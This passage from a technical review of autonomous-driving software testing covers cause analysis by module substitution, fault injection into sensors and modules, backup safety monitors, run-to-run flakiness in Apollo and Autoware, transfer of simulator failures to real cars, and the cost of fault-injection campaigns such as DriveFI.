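To check the verdicts, the researchers reran each failure and, starting at the blamed module's first error in that half second, replaced its output with a perfect one. The collision disappeared in 89.2% of the perception cases, 89.3% of the prediction cases and all of the planning and control cases. No perfect planner exists, so they used immediate braking for the last group. That makes its result weak evidence, because braking can prevent a collision whichever module caused it.

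### Replacing a module to find the cause

MoDitector's check is an example of cause analysis by substitution, which starts from a failure and replaces a suspect output with a perfect one to see whether the failure disappears. This can show that a crash would not have happened without the error. Fault injection does the reverse, replacing a correct output with a wrong one to see whether a failure appears, so it can show that an error is enough to cause a crash in a given scenario.

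According to *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), small failures in early modules tend to show up later in the pipeline, which makes their source hard to find. Engineers therefore need a method that helps them trace a failure back to the module where it began.

Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, illustrate the problem with the crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.2 seconds before the impact but took her for a stationary vehicle. Each time it later changed its classification, it erased the record of her movement, so it predicted that she would stay where she was and planned a path around a stationary object. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact.

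The fault could lie in perception, prediction or planning. Prediction was wrong, but perhaps only because perception had erased the object's history. A planner that slowed down for any object it could not identify might have avoided the crash anyway. To separate these possibilities, an engineer can rerun the scenario in a simulator with one module working perfectly.

Wan and colleagues built a tool that does this for Apollo 7.0. The tool takes perfect perception, prediction and localisation from the simulator's own data. For perfect control, it moves the car exactly along the planned path. It has no perfect planner to substitute, so it finds planning errors by elimination:

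1. The tool reruns the failed scenario with perfect substitutes for the other modules. If the failure still happens, planning is responsible.
2. If the failure disappears, the tool makes one module perfect at a time until it finds the one whose replacement prevents the failure.
3. It then searches for the latest moment at which that module could still have prevented the failure by working correctly.

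The last step uses a binary search to find the latest message from which correcting the module still prevents the crash. If the module sent 1,000 messages, the tool first makes its output perfect from message 500 onwards. If the car still crashes, the correction came too late and the tool tries an earlier start; if the car is safe, it tries a later one. The search takes about ten reruns. In the van example, it would find a message about half a second after the van came into view, when the car's 10 m margin ran out.

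The reruns never match the original exactly, because small timing differences change the car's path. The tool therefore treats two messages as equivalent if the car had nearly the same position, speed and acceleration when it sent them.

Wan and colleagues tested the tool on eight real bugs and on faults they injected themselves. Injection was useful because they knew the right answers for those faults in advance. The tool identified the correct module every time and the correct message in every case except one control fault, where it was off by less than a second. It took up to about 20 minutes per failure, but about three minutes when planning was at fault.

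The eight real bugs are a weak test of whether the tool can identify the faulty module. Seven of them were in planning, so a tool that always named planning would have got seven right. The injected faults are better evidence because they covered all five modules.

The tool also assumes that each failure has one responsible module. Wan and colleagues justify this by noting that a Waymo car can drive 18,000 miles without a human taking over, so two independent bugs are very unlikely to occur in the same mile. But errors in different modules are not always independent, because one difficult object can cause errors in several of them.

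Wang and colleagues found such cases in Autoware's perception. In one, the car failed to detect a traffic cone. The lidar detection network sometimes missed the cone, and a later filter that removes doubtful detections deleted it even when the network had found it. Replacing the filter's output with a perfect one makes the cone reappear. If the search stopped there, an engineer would repair the filter, and the car would still miss the cone whenever the network did.

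Their method corrects the earlier modules first. If the failure persists, at least one later module must also be wrong. It then checks the earlier modules separately, with their own test for whether the output is correct. They compared it with the tool from Wan and colleagues on seven groups of real faults, generating 100 failing scenarios for each.

| Share of responsible modules that the tool identified | Wang and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
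|---|---|---|
| Real faults | 95% | 56% |
| One injected fault | 98% | 91% |
| Several injected faults | 90% | 43% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older tool, which was designed to choose between the main modules of a stack rather than between ten steps inside perception. A tool also counted as successful in the results for real faults if it explained one route by which the object was lost, although an object can be lost by several routes at once when camera and lidar are combined. When Wang and colleagues required their own tool to name the modules on every route, its score, which combines missed and wrongly blamed modules, fell from 97% to 78%.

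They also drove a real car running Autoware around a small community and recorded two perception failures. In one, the car missed a pedestrian standing next to a parked car about 13 m ahead. Their method traced this to the step that groups lidar points into objects, and correcting that step's output made the pedestrian appear. The same step had merged a cyclist with a nearby car in one of the simulated failures.

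Deleting the pedestrian from the data that perception sends to planning could have produced the same symptom. Fault injection can therefore show how planning would respond to a missed pedestrian before anyone has found a situation in which perception misses one, but it cannot show that perception is likely to miss pedestrians beside parked cars.

Substitution usually narrows a failure to a module, and the engineer still has to find the faulty code. In one case, Wan and colleagues compared a failing planning step with a similar one that had worked. This narrowed about 400,000 lines of code to 53 that only the failing step had executed, including the faulty ones. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) presents a tool for finding the faulty code and describes planning as the main source of failures in Apollo and Autoware.

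The method also needs a scenario that an engineer can rerun. A failure on a real road leaves only a recording, and its details may be impossible to recreate. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a way to rank possible causes from the recording alone. This approach cannot directly test whether the failure would disappear if a suspected cause were removed.

### Testing a safety monitor

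Some vehicles have a backup system or safety monitor that takes over when the main software makes a dangerous mistake. The monitor doesn't intervene while the main software drives well, so even many successful scenario tests provide almost no evidence of whether it works. A scenario search may produce a few mistakes for it to catch, but an injection test can produce any mistake the tester wants, as often as needed.

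Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, used injection to compare two monitors in CARLA. The main driver was TransFuser++, a neural network that uses cameras and lidar. Both monitors use a simple lidar method to look for obstacles that the network has missed. The method is simple enough to prove mathematically that it will detect any obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

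$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the settings. From this rule, engineers can work out the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time.

The older monitor brakes hard for any nearby obstacle that the network has missed, even one in the next lane. The newer one also uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores the rest.

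The researchers imitated a missed obstacle by recording the network's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. They ran each version ten times in each of two situations.

| | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Collided in every run | Finished all 10 runs, in about 10.5 s |
| With older monitor | No collisions | No collisions, finished 1 run |
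| With newer monitor | No collisions | No collisions, finished 7 runs, in about 15 s |

The obstacle in the next lane was harmless, so the right-hand column measures unnecessary stops. The newer monitor caused far fewer. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car never finished a run with either monitor, because each run ended when the car stopped. In a separate test with a planner that could accept warnings from the monitor, the car steered around the obstacle and finished 29 of 39 runs.

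The network alone was certain to collide, since the replayed commands could not respond to anything. A real network might miss the obstacle for a second and then detect it. The tests also used only stationary obstacles on roads without traffic and assumed that the lidar worked and that the lane estimates were right.

The assumption about lanes matters most, because the newer monitor trusts the network for that information. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane error causes an unsafe action directly, $f_2$ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the chance that a lane error misleads the monitor. If the network gets both the lanes and the obstacle wrong, the chances of an unsafe action are:

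| Version | Formula | With $f_1 = 0.5$, $f_2 = 0.8$, $f_3 = 0.5$ (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Older monitor | $f_1$ | 50% |
| Newer monitor | $f_1 + f_2 f_3 (1 - f_1)$ | 70% |
| No monitor | $f_1 + f_2 (1 - f_1)$ | 90% |

Bansal and colleagues accept this extra risk in exchange for fewer unnecessary stops. They point out that a car with wrong lane estimates is in danger with either monitor. Measuring the extra risk would require injecting a lane error and a missed obstacle together, which their experiments did not do.

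A monitor can also work as designed and still miss a type of mistake. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, injected faults into high-level commands, such as which way to go next, in a simplified highway simulator. A faulty command could make the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or use up too much of its fuel budget. Each fault began at a point where it would matter, for example as the car approached a checkpoint. All of these mistakes can happen without the car coming close to a collision.

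They ran each monitor on 108 faulty missions.

| Monitor | Share of missions completed | Share of faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| Standard safety monitor | 44% | 0% |
| Checks whether the car is breaking a mission rule now | 44% | 41% |
| Predicts both safety and mission progress | 73% | 59% |

The standard monitor checked for unsafe driving and had no information about the mission, so it detected nothing. The monitor that checked only the present state detected many faults, but usually too late to save the mission. The predictive monitor estimates where a command will lead over several steps and rejects it if it would make the mission impossible.

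A scenario test of the same car would have shown this gap only if the planner made such mistakes by itself. The fault-injection experiment also included runs with no fault, in which the predictive monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. The sample was probably very small, because all the mission completion rates in that test are multiples of one sixth.

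Thirty missions still failed with the predictive monitor. In all 30, the backup controller took over but could not recover. Unsafe driving occurred in 24, and traffic was dense in 21. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the backup controller was too weak for the situations it had to handle.

### Faults that matter only in demanding situations

The van example can also show a combined failure. The ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s and needs 40 m to stop.

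| Invented run | Distance to the van when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Van appears at 50 m, no fault | 50 m | Stops 10 m short |
| Van appears at 45 m, no fault | 45 m | Stops 5 m short |
| Van appears at 50 m, fault hides it for 0.3 s | 44 m | Stops 4 m short |
| Van appears at 45 m, fault hides it for 0.3 s | 39 m | Hits the van at about 3 m/s |

This car would pass a scenario search that stopped at 45 m and an injection test that used only the 50 m scenario. It crashes only when the fault occurs at the shorter distance.

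Yu and colleagues measured the same effect with hardware-in-the-loop testing. Their own camera-only driving stack ran on an NVIDIA Jetson, a computer used in robots and vehicles, while a separate workstation simulated the road and sent it camera images. The stack processed ten frames a second. They dropped frames by delaying the frames' timestamps, as *FaultGene* does. A mission failed if the car left its lane or hit another vehicle.

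| Camera frames lost | Following a vehicle | Sharp curve | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.58% | 100% | 97.08% |
| 2% | 99.58% | 99.58% | 87.50% |
| 5% | 97.92% | 96.25% | 73.75% |
| 10% | 94.16% | 88.75% | 54.58% |

The percentages are all multiples of 1/240, so each probably comes from 240 runs, enough to rule out chance as the cause of the large differences. *FaultGene* uses matching figures as its reference. The table has no row for a car that loses no frames, so it doesn't show how often overtaking fails without a fault, though the 1% row suggests about 3% at most.

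With 10% of frames lost, following failed in about 6% of runs and overtaking in 45%. If the effects of the manoeuvre and the fault simply added up, overtaking would have failed in about 9%. When overtaking, the car has to judge gaps in two lanes while it moves between them, so a late image is more likely to matter.

Losing one frame in ten is a mild fault, because at ten frames a second the car usually goes only 0.2 seconds without a new image. A failure rate of 45% may therefore partly reflect weaknesses in this research stack, and a commercial one with several kinds of sensor might do much better.

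The effect of bit flips also depended on the situation. On sharp curves, mission success fell from 90.67% with one fault in the control software to 66.90% with five. Planning faults did more damage in overtaking than in the other two manoeuvres. In one overtaking run, flipped bits in perception made the vehicle ahead disappear for three frames. The planner treated the space as empty road, and the car crashed. A tester who injected planning faults only while the car was following another vehicle would underestimate their effect.

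Testing every fault in every scenario is impractical. DriveFI had 98,400 possible faults per scenario, and AV-FUZZER ran about 330 scenarios in its first 20 hours, which would make about 32 million pairs. Testers can reduce the number of runs by injecting faults only into the near misses that a scenario search finds, since those have the smallest safety margins. Some tools, such as FADE, already search for faults and scenarios together.

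A demanding situation can also cause the fault. Yu and colleagues kept adding vehicles and other objects to the simulated road. With more than 40 objects in a frame, the stack's average response time exceeded 100 milliseconds, which they treat as the limit for safe driving. Tracking so many objects had overloaded the computer, without any injected delay.

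## Do the failures recur when a test is repeated or moved to a real car?

Small timing differences between runs of the same scenario can change the result of a test. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Apollo in which the ego vehicle drives around a stationary car while another car waits at a red light. In some runs, the ego vehicle turned left from a lane meant for going straight, cut off the waiting car and hit it. In 16 of 20 runs, it stopped well behind the waiting car and avoided the collision.

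### Where the differences come from

The planning modules of Apollo and Autoware are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same trajectory. In a live simulation, however, the input varies because the modules run in parallel at their own rates. When a new prediction arrives, the planner uses the latest messages it has received about the route, the traffic lights and the car's position. If a position message arrives a few milliseconds later than in the previous run, the planner uses an older one. The trajectory then changes slightly, so the car is in a slightly different place when the planner next runs, and the difference can grow until the planner chooses another manoeuvre.

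The simulator itself can make test results vary. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning that they could pass once and then fail with nothing changed. The causes included simulator bugs and the rendering engine. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists the varying run time of a neural network and communication delays in ROS as causes of flakiness for a mobile robot. In the experiments for *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), between 1% and 5% of tests were flaky, depending on what counted as a failure.

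Huai and colleagues measured how often collisions recur in Apollo's built-in simulator. They took 6,158 scenarios from eight search tools, including AV-FUZZER and DoppelTest, and ran each one ten times. In the first run, 658 scenarios ended in a collision. Between 86% and 91% of those collisions recurred in each later run, but only 471 (72%) recurred in all nine.

If every collision had the same 88% chance of recurring, only about a third would have recurred nine times in a row. Most of the collisions are therefore stable, and the 187 unstable ones recurred between half and two-thirds of the time.

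The figure of 187 equals 658 minus 471, so it seems to leave out scenarios that passed at first and crashed later. A company that wants to rely on a pass needs to know how often that happens.

### Replaying only the planner

The DeFT tool creates repeatable tests from unrepeatable simulations. It records the messages between modules during a run, then works out which ones the planner used for each trajectory. The planner can't have used a message published after the trajectory, probably used the most recent ones, and never uses an older message than it used in the previous pass. DeFT then runs the planner alone on the reconstructed input and checks whether it produces the same trajectory.

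DeFT's replay matched the original trajectory exactly in 97% of 231,463 planning passes, while rerunning the whole scenario did so in about 0.5%. DeFT also reproduced the faulty trajectory behind each of the 658 collisions on every attempt.

Huai and colleagues applied the method to Autoware too, using its official test suite. Autoware's planned trajectories also differed between repeated runs, but usually only slightly, perhaps because many of the scenarios involved driving straight. The Autoware tests compared trajectories and did not count changed verdicts, so the collision figures apply only to Apollo.

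DeFT preserves one planning mistake for an engineer to study, but the full simulation is as unpredictable as before. DeFT can also pass a faulty repair, because a replayed test stops failing once the planner no longer produces the old trajectory, even if the new one leads to a different collision.

### How many golden runs?

If a guided search scores each scenario from a single run, it can discard a scenario that crashes one time in five, or spend time on one that came close to a crash by chance. One response is to run each test in two simulators and put more trust in results on which they agree, as discussed in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025). This removes failures caused by one simulator's quirks, but also real failures that only one of the two simulates well enough to show.

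Fault injection has an extra problem because it compares a run with the fault to a golden run without it. In the left-turn scenario, Apollo crashes in about one run in five. If a tester injects a fault that has no effect, a single golden run has an 80% chance of passing and the injected run has a 20% chance of crashing. Both happen in about 16% of such experiments, and the tester would then blame the harmless fault for the crash.

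With ten golden runs, the chance of seeing no crash and wrongly treating the scenario as safe falls to 11%. Jha and colleagues ran 50 golden runs for each DriveFI scenario, and none was hazardous. This is strong evidence that hazards are rare without an injected fault, but it is still compatible with a hazard in up to about 6% of runs. A tester who wants to show that a fault causes an occasional failure also has to repeat the injected run and compare the failure rates with and without the fault.

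### Pairing each faulty run with a clean one

FADE, the tool from *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, builds this comparison into its search. Tian and colleagues modelled 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. Some come from damage, such as a cracked lens, a sensor knocked out of position on a bumpy road or a failing laser beam. Others come from the surroundings, such as snow on the lens, glare or signals from another car's lidar.

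Each fault model changes the sensor data according to a formula with adjustable parameters. For rain on the camera lens, the formula is:

$$I_r = (1 - L)\,I + L\,\big(t\,I + (1 - t)\,N\big)$$

Here $I$ is the brightness of a pixel in the clean image, $L$ is 1 where a streak of water covers the pixel and 0 elsewhere, $t$ is the transparency of the water, and $N$ is random noise that imitates refraction. Pixels outside the streaks do not change. The length, angle and transparency of the streaks are adjustable.

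FADE then searches for harmful parameter values:

1. It generates 100 scenarios for each fault, based on real traffic data, in which other road users come close enough to interact with the ego vehicle.
2. It runs each scenario without the fault and continues only if Apollo drives safely.
3. It creates four random versions of the fault, such as four patterns of rain, and runs the scenario with each.
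4. It scores each version by how much it shortens the estimated time to a collision and how far it moves the car from its fault-free path.
5. It recombines and alters the best versions, and stops when the top four have stayed the same for three generations.

A violation is colliding, blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light or failing to reach a destination that the car reached without the fault. FADE attributes a violation to the fault only if the paired run without the fault has no violations. It also requires more than five versions of the fault to cause violations in a scenario, which gives some protection against chance results.

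Tian and colleagues tested Apollo ten times in the SORA-SVL simulator. The table gives some of the average counts, which appear to be out of 100 scenarios.

| Camera fault | Violations | Lidar fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Turned on its mount | 95 |
| Colour noise | 33.3 | Shifted on its mount | 90.6 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Partly covered lens | 25.8 | Rain or snow on the sensor | 85.8 |
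| Raindrops | 10.2 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Turned on its mount | 0.6 | Lost laser beams | 60.8 |
| Mist | 0.2 | Faulty circuits | 51 |

The 24 faults caused about 835 violations per repetition, and the 8 lidar faults caused about 615 of these. Seven of the 16 camera faults caused fewer than three each. Apollo relies on lidar for distances, so it still works with a slightly turned camera, but a turned lidar puts every object in the wrong place and the camera data can't correct that.

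A shift in the camera's colour balance caused violations only at traffic lights. When the image turned reddish, Apollo mistook a green light for red, stopped and blocked traffic. When it turned yellowish, Apollo mistook a yellow light for green and drove through. The published counts combine these events with collisions, so the 95 reported for a turned lidar are not necessarily all crashes.

Tian and colleagues found fewer violations when they replaced the guided search with the same number of random fault versions. The totals were similar across the ten repetitions, but each repetition used new parameter values for the scenarios, so the similar totals don't show that any particular violation would happen again. The evidence therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the faults have predictable, deterministic effects.

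### From the simulator to a real Apollo car

Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a real car running Apollo 6.0. They chose faults that had caused many violations and would not damage the sensors. For each fault they picked ten violations, one from each repetition, and did this five times. Cardboard boxes represented the other road users.

| Fault | How the team reproduced it | Average share of violations that recurred |
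|---|---|---|
| Partly covered lens | Paper over part of the lens | 60% |
| Dirt on the lens | Coloured confetti | 62% |
| Turned lidar | Changed the mounting angle | 82% |
| Shifted lidar | Moved the mounting position | 80% |
| Strong light on both sensors | Bright flashlight | 92% |

Overall, about 188 of the 250 attempts reproduced the violation. Tian and colleagues do not explain why the others failed. Non-determinism may account for some of these failures, since 9% to 14% of Apollo's collisions failed to recur in each of Huai's reruns in an unchanged simulator.

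The boxes are another likely cause, because a camera-based detector might treat a cardboard box differently from a pedestrian or a car. According to Tian and colleagues, the serious camera faults caused violations when nearby objects changed how they were moving, which is hard to imitate with a box. The search had also chosen exact values, but the team had to place the paper and confetti by hand.

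The gap between camera and lidar may also arise because the camera failures depended more on the details of the scenario. In simulation, a turned lidar caused a violation in 95 of 100 scenarios, so even a rough real-world copy of one should produce a violation. A partly covered lens caused violations in only about 26, so the real test had to match the simulated scenario more closely.

The physical tests could also exaggerate the agreement between simulation and the real car. Tian and colleagues describe no fault-free drives with the real car, so some of its failures may have been caused by the set-up rather than the fault. They tested only faults that had caused violations in simulation, so we can't tell from their results how often a fault that looked harmless in simulation would be dangerous on the road.

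An earlier track experiment with an Apollo car, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), repeated both tests that had failed in simulation and tests that had been safe. In 8 track runs of two failed tests, the car broke the safety rule again in 5. In one of these, it braked, repeatedly inched forward while the pedestrian hesitated, and then hit the pedestrian. Of the tests that were safe in simulation, only a marginal one led to a violation on the track.

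*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports these results as 62.5% of unsafe simulated scenarios leading to real collisions and 93.3% of safe ones remaining safe. The 62.5% is 5 runs out of 8, but only one of those five was a collision. With eight runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

Results also varied widely between track runs. In one test, the closest distance to the pedestrian ranged from 3 to 14 m. In another, the car came within 1.94 m on the track, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. One track run is therefore not enough to tell whether the simulator was wrong or the car drove differently that time.

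### What simulators get wrong

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used a small model car on an indoor track to separate the causes of such differences. They tested a neural network that steers directly from camera images and a modular stack that uses lidar. Both systems drove the same courses in simulation and in reality. In a third set-up, called mixed reality, the real car drove with virtual obstacles inserted into its sensor data.

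| Failed runs | Real car | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular stack, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Simulation showed failures on the difficult course that did not occur in reality, and it missed real failures in the other two tests. The network had learned from real images, so it was not used to rendered ones. In the unfamiliar room, the simulator probably left out the visual clutter that confused the network in reality. The modular stack failed because of its lidar perception, which worked better on clean simulated data than on real data. When the researchers gave its planner the true obstacle positions, the stack finished every run in both simulation and reality.

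The simulator's vehicle physics was also inaccurate. Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one, and its left turns were much tighter. But giving the modular stack the true obstacle positions reduced the distance between its simulated and real paths from 1.37 m to 0.25 m, so perception errors mattered more than physics in this experiment. The car was tiny, the simulator was not photorealistic and each test had only a few runs, so a full-size car in a better simulator might show a smaller gap between simulation and reality.

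Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, also judge a simulator by what it is used to test. One that is good enough for planning or control may be unsuitable for perception, sensor effects or hardware timing.

The behaviour of simulated road users is harder to check. A tester can compare a rendered image with a photograph, but usually has no recording of how a pedestrian would respond to this car inching forward. The problem is worse in an injection test, because a fault can make the ego vehicle do things that drivers seldom see. Real drivers might brake or swerve to avoid it, but a scripted car continues as programmed.

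Most research on the gap between simulation and reality can show that a simulated input looks more realistic, but not that simulated and real tests give the same result. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce this gap. Of these, 84 dealt with perception alone and 15 with the behaviour of road users alone. While 107 compared sensor data or perception results, only 34 reported a safety outcome such as collisions.

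### Do the injected values resemble real faults?

A tester who writes errors directly into the perception output avoids the rendering problem, but then has to justify the errors. With the hallucination injector, for example, the tester must show that a real perception module loses vehicles as often, and for as long, as the injector makes them disappear.

Tian and colleagues found that the number of violations depended heavily on the fault model. They compared their own sensor faults with similar ones from an existing benchmark, using the same scenarios and the same search. Misaligned sensors caused 95.9 violations with their model and 52.5 with the benchmark's. Overexposure caused 28.1 with their model and 9.6 with the benchmark's.

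They present the higher numbers as a sign that FADE is more effective. But a fault model that is too severe can also cause more violations, and the comparison includes no data from damaged sensors to show which version is more realistic. The physical tests help only partly, because the team copied the simulated faults onto a real car. The tests show that confetti on a real lens has similar effects to simulated dirt, but not that mud from the road does.

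The parameter limits also need evidence, because a worst-case search tends towards the most damaging values in its range. If that range includes a lidar tilt that no mount would allow, or one that the car would detect at startup, the search may find violations that could never happen on the road.

A short simulated drive also cannot establish how a driving stack copes with slow wear. Tian and colleagues suggest that Apollo tolerates an ageing lidar relatively well because it can gradually rely more on other sensors. But each drive in their tests started with a given version of the fault, so Apollo never had months to adapt.

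### Can a campaign cover every fault?

DriveFI's 98,400 possible faults per scenario were all single faults lasting one frame. Allowing two of these faults in the same run would give about 4.8 billion pairs. Real errors can also take values between the listed ones.

Farooqui and Sangchoolie (*Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems*, 2023) consider exhaustive fault-injection campaigns impractical. They propose combining injection with formal methods, which prove mathematically what a model of a system can and cannot do. If a proof showed that a range of faults could never break a safety requirement, testers would not need to simulate those faults.

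They tried this on a simple case in SUMO, a traffic simulator. One car follows another along 750 m of a three-lane road. The cars must not collide, must reach the end and must not exceed 36 m/s. In one approach, they translated the vehicle models into logic and used a SAT solver, a program that looks for values making a logical formula true. The solver would look for fault parameters that break a requirement, and SUMO would then check them. In the other approach, a learning algorithm ran the simulator repeatedly to build a simplified model of normal and faulty behaviour.

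Both approaches ran into state-space explosion, in which the number of possible situations grows too fast to analyse. The learning algorithm often never finished. More abstract models were easier to handle but gave little useful guidance on which faults to inject. The case involved no cameras or neural networks, so a full driving stack would be far harder to analyse. Even a successful proof would apply only to the model, and the real software could behave differently.

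Non-determinism makes complete coverage harder still. SUMO is deterministic, but the formal model became non-deterministic once the researchers added faulty parameters. With a stack like Apollo, one safe run per listed fault would not show that all the faults were harmless, because some might cause a crash in only one run out of five.

Farooqui and Sangchoolie also suggest a more limited combination, in which testers first search for the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and then inject faults there. Like injecting faults only into near misses, this leaves most of the fault space untested.

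## What does each method cost?

A simulation campaign requires access to the software, computing time and engineers' time. Both methods need the simulator, which uses most of the computing time.

### Access to the software

A scenario test can treat the stack as a closed box, so a carmaker can test a stack it bought from a supplier without seeing the code. Tools that score one module at a time, such as MoDitector, also have to read that module's output, but they don't change it.

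| Test | What the tester needs | What the tester changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Sensor inputs and output commands | Nothing in the stack |
| Fault in sensor data or commands | Sensor inputs and output commands | The link between simulator and stack |
| Fault in a message between modules | Names and formats of the messages | The message settings |
| Fault in a network weight | The network's file | That file |
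| Fault in a variable inside a module | Source code | The code, followed by a new build |
| Fault in a processor register | An injection tool that works with the processor and its driver | The running program |

A message hook takes little effort to add to a modular stack. Lambertini and colleagues use a configuration file to list the topics they want to intercept. The hook passes messages through unchanged until someone configures a fault, so it can stay in place during ordinary runs.

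Changing a network weight doesn't need a new build either. Schmedding and colleagues edited the saved network before each run, and the driving software loaded the damaged file at the start, so the fault is present from the first frame. Starting it partway through a drive would take extra work.

DriveFI, the tool that predicts which faults are critical, needed the driving software's source code. Jha and colleagues searched it by hand for the variables that hold each module's output, marked them, added an injection library and recompiled the software. They noticed no difference in its running time. An engineer may have to repeat some of this work whenever an update changes those variables.

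The team's GPU injector worked with DriveAV but not with Apollo, because the two needed different versions of the GPU driver software. Fixing the mismatch would have required help from the vendor, so the team injected no GPU faults into Apollo.

### The size of a campaign

The computing time for a campaign that tries every combination is:

$$T = S \times F \times M \times t$$

Here $S$ is the number of scenarios, $F$ the number of fault types, $M$ the number of moments at which a fault can start, and $t$ the time per run. If the stack is non-deterministic, the tester also has to multiply by the number of repeats.

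Injecting each of 41 fault types into each of the 2,400 frames in one DriveFI scenario, at 9 minutes per run, would take 885,600 minutes, or 615 days. The three Apollo scenarios together would take about five years. Jha points out in *Design and Assessment of Safe Autonomous Vehicles* that the software changes much faster than that, so the results would be out of date before the campaign ended.

The DriveFI paper also gives 272 days for the same search, but a footnote to that sentence gives 615. At 272 days, each run would take about four minutes. The intended figure is probably 615 days, because the paper's claimed speed-up depends on it and Jha's slides put the full search at two years. The abstract published with the conference version gives neither number.

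The number of possible injection times alone can make a campaign impractical. In the openpilot tests by Zhao and colleagues, a 60-second drive has 6,000 time steps. Trying a single fault at every step would take 100 hours if the simulator ran in real time. Using a trigger to choose the injection time reduces the 6,000 possibilities to one. Rubaiyat and colleagues needed 1,128 triggered runs for each of their five scenarios, and an ordinary PC with 16 GB of memory was enough.

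The number of faults can be even larger. Supercombo, openpilot's driving network, has 186 million bits in its weights. Flipping each one in its own one-minute run would take about 350 years.

Random sampling avoids this problem if the tester only wants to know how often faults cause trouble. Schmedding and colleagues injected 1,000 random faults, which is enough to estimate a hazard rate to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, no matter how many faults are possible. But that margin is too wide for rare events. Only about one in 1,000 of their random openpilot runs ended in an accident, and 1,000 runs were too few to tell whether the true rate was 0.1% or several times higher.

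Scenario tests have no fault types or injection moments to multiply, but the number of scenarios can grow just as fast. The 100,000 cut-ins in the earlier example would take 250 days to simulate. A guided search runs only a small part of such a list, but it still spends most of its time on simulation. *DriveFuzz* (2022) reports an average of 150 seconds per run, 94% of it in the simulator. The tool's own work took only about nine seconds per run, even though it needed about 300 attempts on average to produce a valid scenario. A faster simulator or a better choice of scenarios could therefore save much more time than a faster search program.

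DriveFuzz found 34 bugs in a week, or about one for every 120 runs. DriveFI found 460 hazards in 561 runs, but the two rates are not comparable because each DriveFuzz bug is a separate defect, while DriveFI's hazards were concentrated in 68 frames and many of them probably expose the same weakness.

### How much time did DriveFI save?

Jha and colleagues say that DriveFI is 3,690 times faster than trying every fault. They divide the 615 days that trying every fault would take by the four hours that DriveFI spent selecting faults. This leaves out the roughly 54 hours it took to simulate the 561 selected faults.

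The paper's comparison also sets the full search of one scenario against a selection that covered three. Correcting both problems gives a speed-up of about 763:

| What the comparison includes | Trying every fault | DriveFI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only, one scenario in the full search | 14,760 h | 4 h | 3,690 |
| Selection and simulation, one scenario in the full search | 14,760 h | 58 h | 254 |
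| Selection and simulation, all three scenarios | 44,280 h | 58 h | 763 |
| The same, plus training runs | 44,280 h | 181–366 h | 121–245 |

The last row is an estimate. To train the prediction model, the team injected each type of fault 20 to 50 times at random moments. For 41 fault types, that is 820 to 2,050 runs, or 123 to 308 hours at nine minutes each. If the team repeated these runs for every scenario, the speed-up would be smaller still. But a team that wants a random baseline would need similar runs anyway.

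The length of a run is also uncertain. Simulating 561 faults in 54 hours works out at 5.8 minutes each, not nine. These runs may have ended early because the car crashed, or the team may have run some of them in parallel. If 5.8 minutes was the normal length, the figure of 763 falls to about 490.

A full search would also find the dangerous faults that DriveFI's model missed. If the model missed as many as it found, the full search would find twice as many hazards as DriveFI, which would halve DriveFI's advantage per hazard.

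Few testers would try every fault, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. They usually pick faults at random instead. If a share $p$ of the faults is dangerous, a tester needs about $3/p$ random runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. About one in 640 of DriveFI's possible faults was dangerous, so random testing would take about 1,900 runs, or 12 days. DriveFI found 460 dangerous faults in two and a half days, not counting training. Including the longest training estimate for the three scenarios, it needed about 15 days. Its advantage over random testing is therefore large if the tester wants many dangerous faults and small if one is enough.

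### Preparing the tests

Before a scenario campaign starts, engineers have to describe the situations and check that the oracle works. DriveFuzz's developers checked theirs by deliberately breaking the driving stack. For example, they switched off traffic-light detection, which made the car run red lights, to test whether the oracle caught the violations.

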